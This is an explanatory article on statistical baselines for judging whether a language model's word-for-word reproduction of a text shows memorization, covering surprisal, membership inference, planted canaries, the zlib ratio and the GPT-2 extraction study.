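# Statistical baselines for ruling out chance reproduction of text by language models

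## What has to be ruled out when a model reproduces a text

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on a very large collection of documents. Sometimes its output matches, word for word, a passage from a novel, a news article or a private file. Authors and newspapers cite such matches in copyright suits, and privacy researchers treat them as leaks. How much a match proves depends on how likely a model trained without the passage would be to produce the same output. A statistical baseline estimates that likelihood.

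In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of Llama 1, a family of models from Meta, on the passage in F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* in which the narrator calls Tom and Daisy careless people. They prompted each model with 50 tokens from the passage (the prefix) and measured the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens in the book (the suffix). For the version with 30 billion parameters, the probability was 35.2%, so anyone who repeated the prompt would get Fitzgerald's exact words about once in three attempts. Meta had trained these models on the novel, but the percentage alone does not establish that.

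### From tokens to the probability of a passage

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 1's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has about 128,000. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words, by the conversion in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

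At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which the token "cat" may have a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The weights determine the distribution, and a separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one token from it and adds that token to the text. The process then repeats.

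The generation probability of a suffix is the product of its token probabilities, each taken after the prompt and the suffix tokens before it. Suppose the prompt is "The dog barked at the" and the suffix has three tokens, "cat next door". Suppose also that at every step the three likeliest tokens together hold 0.80 of the probability. With invented numbers:

| Token | Probability in the full distribution | Probability under top-k sampling, k = 3 |
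|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| next | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| door | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.043 | 0.084 |

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one (here by dividing by 0.80), and draws at random among them. That roughly doubles the chance of "cat next door", from 4.3% to 8.4%. It also makes some continuations impossible. If "moon" ranks fourth at the first step, no suffix that begins with "moon" can appear.

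Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. If "mailman" has probability 0.40 and "cat" has 0.30, it picks "mailman" every time, so the generation probability of "cat next door" is zero. Each prompt has one greedy output, with probability one, and every other continuation has probability zero. A greedy test therefore shows only whether the model reproduces a text from a given prompt, while a sampling test estimates how likely it is to do so.

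A researcher can compute this probability without drawing thousands of samples. They run the model once over the prefix and the true suffix, read off the probability of each suffix token, apply the decoding rule and multiply the results. The 35.2% for *Gatsby* was computed this way, for top-k sampling with k = 40. It is very large for a product of 50 probabilities. If every token had a probability of 90%, the product would be about 0.5%, so to reach 35.2% the tokens must average close to 98%.

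### Luck, predictability and the prompt

A match might come from exposure to the passage, but it might also come from luck, the general predictability of the language, or a prompt that already contains the answer.

The argument that a model could reproduce a text by luck rests on the infinite monkey theorem. In its classical form, which *Infinity in computable probability* (2011) restates, a monkey that presses typewriter keys uniformly at random for an infinite time will almost certainly type the collected works of Shakespeare. The same holds for any finite text. On a keyboard of 26 letters, the chance of typing "banana" in six keystrokes is (1/26)⁶, about one in 309 million, but as the number of monkeys grows, the chance that at least one succeeds approaches certainty. A model also draws its tokens at random, so on this argument a page of Fitzgerald in its output may be an accident.

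Blind chance is too weak a null hypothesis, the assumption that a test sets out to reject. Fifty uniform draws from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens produce a particular passage with probability (1/128,000)⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²⁵⁵. With the smaller vocabulary of Llama 1, the probability is about 10⁻²²⁵. Against this baseline, 35.2% looks like proof of copying, but so would the probability of almost any passage of fluent English. In the study of books, Cooper and colleagues also scored some 62,000 passages from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. Excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable passage had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ under the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, some 239 orders of magnitude above blind chance. The model had no exposure to the novel, but its grasp of English can explain the gap. A test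 against uniform draws would therefore wrongly classify this passage as memorized, with overwhelming confidence.

The same figures also answer people who use the argument to dismiss a match as luck. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of success takes seven attempts for the *Gatsby* suffix and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for the best passage of the 2025 novel, which at a thousand attempts per second is around 950,000 years. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the right question is how many attempts a model needs to output a given string compared with similar text from outside its training data, not whether it could output the string at all.

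The analogy also fails because the monkey can type anything, whereas a model's sampling method can make some passages impossible. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and a 32,000-token vocabulary excludes 31,960 tokens at every step, so some passages have a probability of exactly zero. Setting the temperature, which flattens the distribution as it rises, to an enormous value could turn a model into something like the monkey, but people do not use models that way.

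The serious alternative explanation to memorization is general predictability, the probability that a capable model gives to text outside its training data because grammar, style, stock phrases or the preceding context make that text easy to guess. A run of consecutive page numbers is an extreme case. Cooper gives a more ordinary example, "two cups on the table". A model might have memorized this phrase from a particular book, but any good model of English could also produce it without having memorized it, and the phrase alone is not enough to determine which happened. The useful null hypothesis therefore assumes a capable model and a text of the same kind as the tested passage, with no exposure to that text.

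The remaining explanation is that the prompt contains the answer. A chatbot that repeats a sentence on request shows only that it can copy. The economist Tyler Cowen turned this point into a general objection when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) recounts his joke that a toothpick infringes too, because any article can be read off it with the right "prompt", meaning the right way of measuring and translating its length. Experiments on books count against the objection, which implies that a long enough prompt could draw out any text, including today's newspaper. Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prefix from the 2025 novel to as much as 800 tokens, and still no suffix unique to the book came near a probability that they would count as reproduction. So a prefix does not supply a passage merely by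 coming before it. Prompts that leak part of the answer are still a hazard, and the leak can be subtle.

### From a probability to a claim about training

Memorization, in the technical sense, means that a model's weights hold information about a particular training sequence. It shows when the model gives that sequence a higher probability than the text's general predictability can explain. Lemley and Cooper compare the model's output distribution to a loaded die, which is still random but lands on three 95% of the time, while the other five faces share the rest.

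Extraction means getting a model to output a memorized sequence. Cooper and Grimmelmann, who write for lawyers, define memorization more strictly. In their definition, a model has memorized a specific piece of training data only if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. They also distinguish extraction, which a user intends, from regurgitation, which they define as any near-exact copy in the output, whatever the user intended.

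Cooper and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, call a sequence a member if the training data contain an exact copy or a near-duplicate of it, and a non-member otherwise. They include near-duplicates because a changed comma or a different division into tokens would otherwise turn a member into a non-member, although the model had trained on essentially the same words. To decide what matches, they fix a length, a measure of distance between sequences and a tolerance, and count any training sequence of that length within the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, only exact copies count.

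A sequence is a "non-member" only if it appears nowhere in the training data. Leaving out one document that contains it is not enough, because other documents may contain it too. The memoir *Careless People* was published in 2025, too late for the training of Llama 3.1, yet the 70-billion-parameter version completes one passage near the start of the book with a probability of 2.8%. The passage is the epigraph, which quotes lines from *The Great Gatsby* that were in print long before the model was trained.

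With these terms in place, the inference from an output to exposure has four steps, which the 2026 paper sets out in this order:

1. Measure the generation probability of the passage under a stated set of prompts and a stated decoding procedure.
2. Compare it with the probabilities that the model gives to similar non-members. If it clears a threshold set from them, general predictability does not explain it.
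3. Conclude that the passage is a member and that the model has memorized it.
4. Only now call the measured figure an extraction probability.

The word "extraction" comes last because it implies that the text was already in the model. A study that counts every match as an extraction has skipped the comparison needed to support that claim. How much the third step adds depends on what is already known about the training data. If the data are public, researchers can check directly whether they include the text, so the test provides evidence only about memorization. If the data are secret, the test is used to infer whether the text was among them.

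Even after chance is ruled out, a match does not show which copy of a passage the model trained on. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it nonetheless gave high probabilities to a few passages, including verses from Deuteronomy and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The book quotes both, but they are also widely available online. The match with the speech is therefore good evidence that Phi 4 trained on the speech, but almost no evidence that it trained on Coates's book.

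The comparison in the second step can wrongly declare a non-member memorized, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members for which this happens. In an experiment in the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They supplied 50 tokens of each and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the members, against a false-positive rate of 1.84%. Even this low rate matters because the model reproduced few members, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions (1.84 out of 7.54). With suffixes of 50 tokens, the corresponding figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match behind the 0.04% was text that had in fact been in the training data. Cooper and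 colleagues then build a calibrated test, in which the researcher chooses the false-positive rate in advance.

### Why a failed attempt says little

A model's failure to reproduce a text does not show that the text was absent from its training data. The record of Richard Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta establishes that his novel *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of the company's Llama models. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of the novel and let it continue, the same kind of procedure that had produced a near-exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. They tried prompts of several lengths, and none produced anything close to Kadrey's text.

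Models usually fail to reproduce text they were trained on. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B memorized, on average, about 0.6% of the sequences in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used for training. An attempt to reproduce a passage picked at random from that collection would therefore fail more than 99 times in 100, even though the model was trained on the passage. It would fail about as often for a passage the model had not been trained on, so a failure gives almost no evidence of whether a passage was in the training data.

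A model may have memorized a passage even if an attempt to extract it fails. A different prefix might produce the passage. Greedy decoding misses sequences that sampling finds, and a search for exact matches misses copies that differ by a semicolon. In a commercial product, a filter may block the output before it reaches the user. The continuation for *Sandman Slim* was new prose, but its narrator introduced himself as James Stark, known to his friends as Sandman Slim, and the prompt had contained neither name. The model may have learned them from the novel or from other people's writing about it.

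## How length and predictability set the probability of a passage

A model's chance of reproducing a passage shrinks with each token, at a rate that depends on how predictable the text is. A model can assign 50 tokens of a standard software licence a probability of one in a thousand, and 50 tokens of new fiction a probability with dozens of zeros after the decimal point. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, makes such different values easier to compare.

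### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, a token with a probability of 1/8 has three bits, and a certain token has none. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so the surprisal of a passage is the sum over its tokens:

surprisal = −log₂ P(suffix | prefix) = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

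Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the suffix tokens, in order. The generation probability is 2 to the power of minus the surprisal, so each extra bit halves it and ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand. The *Gatsby* suffix, which has a generation probability of 35.2% under Llama 1, has a total surprisal of 1.5 bits across its 50 tokens. The most probable passage of the 2025 novel has about 53 bits, and 50 uniform draws from Llama 3.1's vocabulary have about 850.

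Entropy is surprisal averaged over everything a source might produce, and the entropy rate is that average per symbol in a long text. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy rate of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He defined the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits the most efficient code needs per letter. Its redundancy is how much its structure constrains a text, for example through the high frequency of E or the strong tendency of H to follow T.

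A uniformly random choice among 26 letters and a space carries 4.75 bits. Shannon used word frequencies alone to estimate that English carries 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 bits per letter at an average of 4.5 letters per word. The figure is lower with longer context. He had people guess a text letter by letter, and from the number of guesses they needed he estimated about one bit per letter when the reader can see the previous 100 letters.

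No predictor can beat the entropy rate on average over fresh text from the same source, but a predictor can do far better on a particular passage, either because that passage is unusually easy to predict or because the predictor already contains a copy of it.

### Length counts only through total surprisal

A passage of n tokens that averages h bits per token has probability 2^−(n × h), so its probability depends only on the product of n and h. The table uses assumed values of 0.2 bits per token for a licence clause and 3 bits per token for ordinary prose.

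| Text | Tokens | Bits per token | Total surprisal | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence clause | 50 | 0.2 | 10 bits | about 10⁻³ |
| Ordinary prose | 10 | 3 | 30 bits | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Ordinary prose | 50 | 3 | 150 bits | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Long licence | 750 | 0.2 | 150 bits | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |

These rates are illustrative. Real rates vary with the model and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually divides the same sentence into fewer tokens, so each token tends to carry more bits even if the total stays the same. Rates also depend on the prefix, because the opening words of a licence largely determine the rest. Still, 3 bits per token is plausible for prose. At that rate, 50 tokens, or about 200 characters with spaces, carry 150 bits. This is 0.75 bits per character, a little under Shannon's estimate.

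On these figures, a 500-word match from a licence is weaker evidence than a 37-word match from a novel. A very short string can also have high surprisal. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered 128-bit identifiers from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. These identifiers are 36 characters long, and software generates them largely at random so that no two coincide. The probability of guessing one is around 10⁻³⁸, comparable to that of guessing more than 40 tokens of ordinary prose.

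Perplexity doesn't show this, because it is an average. At the assumed rates, the licence has a perplexity of about 1.15 and the prose a perplexity of 8, whatever their length. Perplexity also doesn't show how unevenly surprisal is spread within a passage. In a copyright notice, most words add almost no surprisal, but if the holder's name has a probability of one in a thousand, it adds about ten bits, as much as the whole licence clause in the table. When a model reproduces such a notice, the name therefore provides nearly all the evidence against chance.

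### Kinds of low-entropy text

In their study of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues first tried to find memorized text by perplexity alone. They drew 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each from the largest version of the model. Those with the lowest perplexity included the complete MIT software licence and several hundred copies of the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live. The researchers checked 100 of the 1,000 lowest-perplexity samples by hand and found memorized text in only nine.

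"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" sorts the unwanted results of its search for memorized text into two groups. "Trivial memorization" is text so common that its reproduction is of no interest, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. "Repeated substrings" are loops such as "I love you. I love you". People rarely write like that, but a model gives a phrase a high probability once it has already repeated a few times. To filter out both groups, the paper compares the model's score with other measures of predictability, including the size of the text after compression with zlib.

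Low-entropy text takes more forms than these two:

| Kind of text | Example | What makes it predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Page numbers, or "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2" | The prefix shows the rule |
| Repeated substrings | A phrase in a loop | The prefix contains the suffix |
| Templates | A chapter index | The form is fixed and only a few slots change |
| Legal boilerplate | Licences, copyright notices | Thousands of documents share the wording |
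| Code headers and markup | The opening lines of a web page | Strict syntax and popular templates |

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) classifies text that a model reproduces by how the model might arrive at it. The study used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset, the Pile, and a complete list of the training sequences for which a 32-token prefix makes the model output exactly the next 32 tokens. A sequence with at least six duplicates in the training data counts as recited, one that follows a repeating or incrementing pattern counts as reconstructed, and everything else counts as recollected.

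Recited text made up the majority at every model size. Recollected text rose from 4.49% of the total in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The amount of reconstructed text barely changed, which suggests that even a tiny model can continue a simple pattern. As Prashanth and colleagues point out, a model can therefore reproduce a patterned sequence perfectly without having trained on it. Their list can't be used to measure how often that happens, because it contains only training sequences. Their two pattern rules also miss a good deal, since much of the "recollected" code follows other templates and much of the "recollected" prose is legal or religious.

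Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested the taxonomy against Pythia's attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. They trained image classifiers to recognize the categories from these weights and scored them by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and reaches 100% for a perfect classifier. The worst-recognized class scored 64.7% with the 2024 categories plus non-memorized text, and 89.0% with only "guess", "recall" and "non-memorized". Fewer classes make the task easier, but the advantage over the best four-class scheme remained after they corrected for that.

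A sequence counts as a guess if the prefix constrains roughly half or more of the suffix tokens, for example by repetition. The model relied on its lower layers to produce guessed sequences and on its upper layers to produce recalled ones. In the lower layers, the attention weights showed direct links between the repeated stretches. Dentan and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of the sequences that extraction tests flag are guesses. The evidence comes from one model family. The label also describes only how the model seems to produce the text, and a guessable sequence may have appeared in the training data many times, so the label doesn't establish whether the model could have produced the sequence without exposure.

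### Whether predictable text is easier to memorize

Models reproduce low-entropy text more often, perhaps because it is easier to guess or easier to memorize.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, gave open models 100 tokens of training text and counted the single-token edits needed to turn each output into the true next 50 tokens, the suffix. They compared this distance with the suffix's entropy, which they computed from token frequencies, not from the model. Distance tended to rise with entropy, but the correlation was only about 0.6 for single passages. When they pooled all suffixes with the same distance and computed the entropy of each pool, the correlation rose to 0.972 for OLMo 1B and 0.945 for OLMo 2 7B.

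Pooling passages helps because 50 tokens cover only about a thousandth of a 50,000-token vocabulary, which is too few for a stable estimate of entropy. But a dispute usually concerns one passage, and at a correlation of 0.6, entropy accounts for only about 36% of the variation between passages. The distance also cannot distinguish memorization from guessing, because a predictable suffix gets a low distance in both cases.

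The calculation should also include the prefix. According to *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), the relevant quantity is the entropy of the suffix given the prefix. When a prefix has many different continuations in the training data, the model is less likely to memorize any one of them.

Training on random strings can distinguish guessing from memorizing. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), researchers trained models on random strings with different entropies. Early in training, the models predicted low-entropy strings more accurately because they could infer the letter frequencies from the preceding letters. Later, they memorized these strings more slowly than the high-entropy ones. The pattern persisted when every string used 26 letters and only the share of the letter "a" changed, so the cause was entropy, not the size of the alphabet.

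Natural language seems to behave differently. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab inserted chosen sequences into the continued training of Pythia and compared normal text with the same tokens in shuffled order. Late in training, the model memorized the shuffled versions less easily. One possible explanation for the difference is that shuffling destroys grammar that a trained model can use, while random letters have no grammar at any entropy. Whatever the explanation, a high rate of reproduction for predictable text does not by itself show that a model memorizes such text well.

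### Why studies test about 50 tokens

A longer suffix separates memorized text from predictable text more clearly because surprisal grows more slowly with length in memorized text. The *Gatsby* suffix averages 0.03 bits per token, and the most probable passage of the 2025 novel averages 1.06. At those rates, ten tokens would have a probability of 81% for *Gatsby* and about 1 in 1,600 for the 2025 novel. Over 50 tokens, the probabilities would be 35% and 10⁻¹⁶, and the gap in surprisal would grow from 10 bits to more than 50.

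Predictability varies within real prose, so among thousands of ten-token stretches some will be far easier to predict than average. Short suffixes therefore produce false positives, as the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 showed. A test with longer suffixes misses more of the text that a model has memorized, because a single wrong token spoils an exact match.

The 50-token length is a compromise between these errors, and nobody derived it from theory. Carlini and colleagues used a 50-token window to find memorized stretches inside longer GPT-2 samples. They chose that length after a quick search over settings and some manual checks. The two taxonomies of Pythia's output use 32-token suffixes. Huang and colleagues started from 50 because it was the popular setup, then tried lengths from 10 to 50 and found that the relation between pooled entropy and distance held across that range.

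No fixed length protects against low-entropy text. The 50-token licence clause in the table has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, almost level with the 0.1% cut-off that some extraction studies use. Researchers therefore add filters:

- Huang and colleagues discard a suffix if at least half of its tokens also occur in the prompt in the same order, with gaps allowed. This removes cases such as a long web address that the model merely copies from the prompt.
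- Prashanth and colleagues use handwritten rules for repeating and incrementing patterns. They also measure how short a text becomes under Huffman coding, which gives frequent symbols shorter codes.
- Where the training data are public, researchers can count duplicates and set aside sequences that occur many times.

These filters catch different kinds of text. The overlap rule lets a licence through if the suffix shares few words with the prompt. Counting duplicates catches the licence but misses a sequence of page numbers that occurs only once. All of the filters may discard text that the model memorized. A passage can also pass them and still be easy to predict. For example, a stock sentence from a business letter contains no loop, no numbers and little overlap with the preceding text.

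### Why a model cannot be its own baseline

It is tempting to measure predictability with the tested model itself, since it already supplies a surprisal for every passage. That surprisal combines two quantities:

observed surprisal = surprisal without exposure − bits saved by memorization

The first quantity on the right is the surprisal that an equally capable model would give without exposure to the passage. The 1.5 bits measured for the *Gatsby* suffix could result from memorization reducing a baseline of 150 bits by 148.5, or a baseline of 2 bits by 0.5. Because one measurement cannot determine both the baseline and the reduction, the baseline has to come from outside the tested model or from that model's scores on other text.

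In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out that any decent model of English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a lower surprisal than "correct horse battery staple", even if it had trained on the second phrase and never on the first. They conclude that a phrase's surprisal can reveal memorization only when compared with the surprisal of other phrases chosen in the same way.

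If a researcher used the tested model's own entropy to discard predictable passages, on the grounds that they prove nothing, the cut-off would remove much of the memorized text the researcher was looking for, starting with the best-memorized passages. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the entropy of models' next-token distributions across 10,000 sentences. Entropy was lowest for fully memorized text, and it also fell as the models grew larger.

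The opposite error is to treat every easy passage as memorized. The Stanford AI Lab describes a list of medical abbreviations that occurs once in the Pile. Given the start of an entry for the enzyme AST, Pythia 6.9B completed its older name, "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase", and went on correctly to the next enzyme. A copy of the model saved before training reached that sequence produced the same words, so what looked like memorization from a single exposure required only what the model had learned elsewhere about enzyme names and list formats.

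Low perplexity is only a rough guide to memorization, and only for some text. Prashanth and colleagues compared the perplexities of memorized and non-memorized sequences in Pythia 12B. The difference was largest for sequences with about six duplicates and almost vanished for those with very many. An outsider testing a model whose training data is secret does not know how often a passage occurred in that data, and so cannot tell whether perplexity is a useful guide for that passage.

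### Exposure to a phrase and exposure to a document

"Without exposure" can also mean either that a model never trained on the words or that it never trained on a particular document containing them. The difference matters for boilerplate such as the MIT licence. A model that had never trained on the licence's text would be unlikely to produce its exact wording, because lawyers could have worded the same permissions in many other ways. GPT-2 outputs the licence because such licences occur thousands of times in its training data. Like Phi 4's match with Obama's speech, this output is evidence that the model trained on the words, but not that it trained on any particular document containing them.

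A model can continue a list of consecutive numbers, such as 4,017 to 4,040, from the pattern in the prompt, even if it never trained on that list. The list and the licence both have low surprisal under the tested model, but for unrelated reasons. In the 2024 taxonomy, the licence is classified as recitation and the list as reconstruction.

The right baseline depends on the question. To test whether a model memorized certain words, a researcher needs a baseline model that trained on no copy of them. The licence is much more probable under the tested model than under this baseline, but the list of numbers is not. To test whether the model trained on one particular document, the researcher needs a baseline that trained on all the other data, including every other copy of the same words. Neither passage is much more probable under the tested model than under this second baseline.

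Many documents mix predictable and unpredictable text. The header of a source file may combine comment marks that the syntax requires, a standard licence, and the programmer's name with a date. If the name and date occur together nowhere else, they are the only part of the header that helps show whether the model trained on that file.

### Random strings planted before training

A researcher can know the baseline exactly by generating text at random and adding it to the training data. Carlini and colleagues introduced this method in *The Secret Sharer* and called the planted strings canaries. They chose nine digits at random and added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the Penn Treebank, a small collection of financial news. They then trained a small language model on this data and computed the total surprisal of the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers.

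The planted sentence had the lowest surprisal, 14.63 bits. The runner-up, which differed in a single digit, had 18.56. The paper converts the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

If the planted string ranks first among a billion possible strings, its exposure is 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits, the highest possible value. If it ranked 1,000th, its exposure would be 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits.

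The random draw makes the comparison exact. If training on the string had left no trace, its rank would be equally likely to be any number from one to a billion. The chance of a rank of r or better would then be r divided by a billion, or 2 to the power of minus the exposure. For rank 1, that is one in a billion. The model may well prefer some digits to others, but this does not affect the calculation because the researchers drew the number at random. They do not have to estimate how predictable the text is, as they would for a sentence from a novel. By chance alone, half of all strings would score about 1 bit or more, so a score slightly above zero is not evidence of memorization.

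Exposure can reveal memorization that never appears in the output. In the same experiment, the most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed the planted number, which starts with 2. The researchers also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary inserted 10,000 times into more than a billion word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, which places it in the top thousandth of the alternatives but is still far too low for anyone to extract it. A much smaller translation model completely memorized a canary after four insertions.

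Ranking every alternative takes a lot of computation and becomes impossible for longer strings. Researchers can instead score a random sample of alternatives and calculate the share to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as the planted string, or canary. If the canary ranks near the top, the sample may contain no such alternatives, so Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled surprisals and extrapolated from it to estimate the share.

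Exposure remains in use as a metric. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of models that predict people's movements, explains it as the amount by which a model reduces the uncertainty of guessing a secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to codes planted in fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples on which developers further train a finished model. There, comparing the true code with its alternatives can detect a slight increase in its probability even when the model never outputs it. Exposure depends on the number of alternatives, so researchers cannot directly compare scores for codes of different lengths. A six-digit code can reach at most 19.9 bits, however firmly the model has memorized it.

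None of this helps with a novel or an article that appeared before anyone planned to test it. Fitzgerald chose the words of his sentence about Tom and Daisy to fit the grammar, the characters and the style of the book, rather than drawing the sentence at random from a list of equally likely ones. A capable model has learned many of the same regularities. If a researcher wrote a thousand alternatives, the original might rank first only because it is better English, so the rank would again fail to separate predictability from memorization.

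A publisher who adds random strings to its pages today can use them to test only models that train on those pages later. The publisher may also have to repeat each string many times. Dentan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models memorized random sequences only after at least a few dozen repetitions. The closest substitute in older documents is a random string that software generated at the time, such as the identifiers that GPT-2 reproduced, but most books and articles contain no such strings.

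## Scores that correct for predictable text without a second model

When a text contains no planted random string, researchers have to estimate how predictable it is. The estimates that need the least compute use only the tested model's token probabilities and a simple measurement of the text, such as its compressed size. Most of these methods come from research on membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. Each method gives the text a single score and classifies it as training data if the score passes a threshold.

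### Perplexity as a test

The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two rank texts in the same order. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the training text, so a low value of either score counts as a sign of membership in the training data.

In a large model, however, the effect is small on average. Carlini and colleagues report that GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on other text. At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier for ordinary prose, a 10% reduction is 0.3 bits per token, whereas a licence clause at 0.2 bits per token is 2.8 bits per token below the same prose. On these figures, the kind of text changes the score about nine times as much as exposure does. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade,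 Qiang and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that simple, short texts get high probabilities whether or not the model trained on them.

This is why perplexity did badly in the first search of GPT-2's output, where most false alarms were phrases repeated in a loop.

### Dividing by the compressed size

A file compressor can also exploit the repetition in loops, without any training. Comparing the model's surprisal with the text's compressed size should therefore filter out the loops and leave the passages that only the model predicts well. The usual choice is zlib, a widely used compression library that works in two stages.

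First, zlib looks for repeats. When at least three characters match a stretch in the previous 32,768 bytes of text, it replaces them with a back-reference, an instruction to go back a certain distance and copy a certain number of characters. Then it applies Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, to the remaining characters and the back-references. For very short texts, zlib normally uses a ready-made code table in which each ordinary letter takes 8 bits, because a custom table would take up more room than it saved.

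The sentence "I love you." written four times, with a space after each full stop, is 48 characters long, and zlib compresses it to 23 bytes. It writes out the first 13 characters and then a single back-reference, which goes back 12 characters and copies 35. "The ferry left Dover before anyone had woken up." is also 48 characters long, but no three-character sequence occurs twice in it, so zlib writes out every character and produces 56 bytes. Both results include six bytes for a header and a checksum.

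The zlib ratio divides the model's surprisal by the compressed size:

zlib ratio = surprisal of the text under the model ÷ size of the text after compression

In the table, the compressed sizes are real and the surprisals are invented. It counts each word and each full stop as one token.

| Text | Surprisal | Perplexity | Compressed size | zlib ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you." four times | 12 bits | 1.7 | 184 bits | 0.065 |
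| Ferry sentence, memorized | 10 bits | 2.0 | 448 bits | 0.022 |
| Ferry sentence, no exposure | 40 bits | 16 | 448 bits | 0.089 |

The loop is the most suspicious of the three by perplexity, but the memorized sentence is the most suspicious by the zlib ratio, with a score about a third of the loop's. A low ratio means the model predicts the text far better than the text's internal repetition would explain. A high ratio means the text is either hard for the model to predict or easy for both the model and the compressor, so a high ratio is not evidence of memorization.

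Published versions of the ratio use different numerators. Carlini and colleagues use the logarithm of the perplexity, which is the loss per token, and Arkhmammadova et al. (2025), in *Win-k*, also divide the loss by the compressed length. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) gives the numerator as the perplexity itself. With a per-token numerator, a text twice as long scores about half as much, because its compressed size roughly doubles while the per-token average stays about the same. The longer text therefore looks more suspicious, although the model predicts it no better. Using the total surprisal, as in the table, avoids this problem.

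There is a theoretical reason for making some such comparison. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under idealized conditions, including a model of unlimited capacity that fits its training set perfectly, the best possible score is

probability of the text under the model ÷ probability of the text in human writing

Nobody knows a text's surprisal without exposure, so every method uses a substitute, and zlib is a crude one. It compresses the ferry sentence to 448 bits, while the sentence's surprisal under the model without exposure is 40 bits. If a researcher used zlib's figure as the surprisal without exposure, any fluent sentence of this length would seem to show about 400 bits of memorization. The ratio can therefore rank texts, but it cannot provide the baseline for a single passage.

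### The extraction experiment on GPT-2

The zlib ratio dates from the study of GPT-2. After their first search, Carlini and colleagues tried again with more varied samples and six scores. They generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long:

- One set came from top-k sampling with k = 40 and no prompt beyond the token that marks the start of a text.
- For another, they set the temperature to 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The model thus began in unusual places but could then follow a memorized text without random detours.
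- For the last, they prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages that they had collected separately.

They ranked each set by each score, which made 18 rankings, and picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each, favouring the highest-ranked and skipping near-duplicates. One of four researchers searched the web for each of these 1,800 samples and marked it as memorized if a non-trivial part of it matched a page exactly. OpenAI then checked the samples against the training data. They found 604 different memorized samples, or 33.5% of the total.

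The table gives the number of memorized samples among the 100 inspected for each combination.

| Score | No prompt | Decaying temperature | Web prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Ratio to the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| zlib ratio | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Ratio to the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
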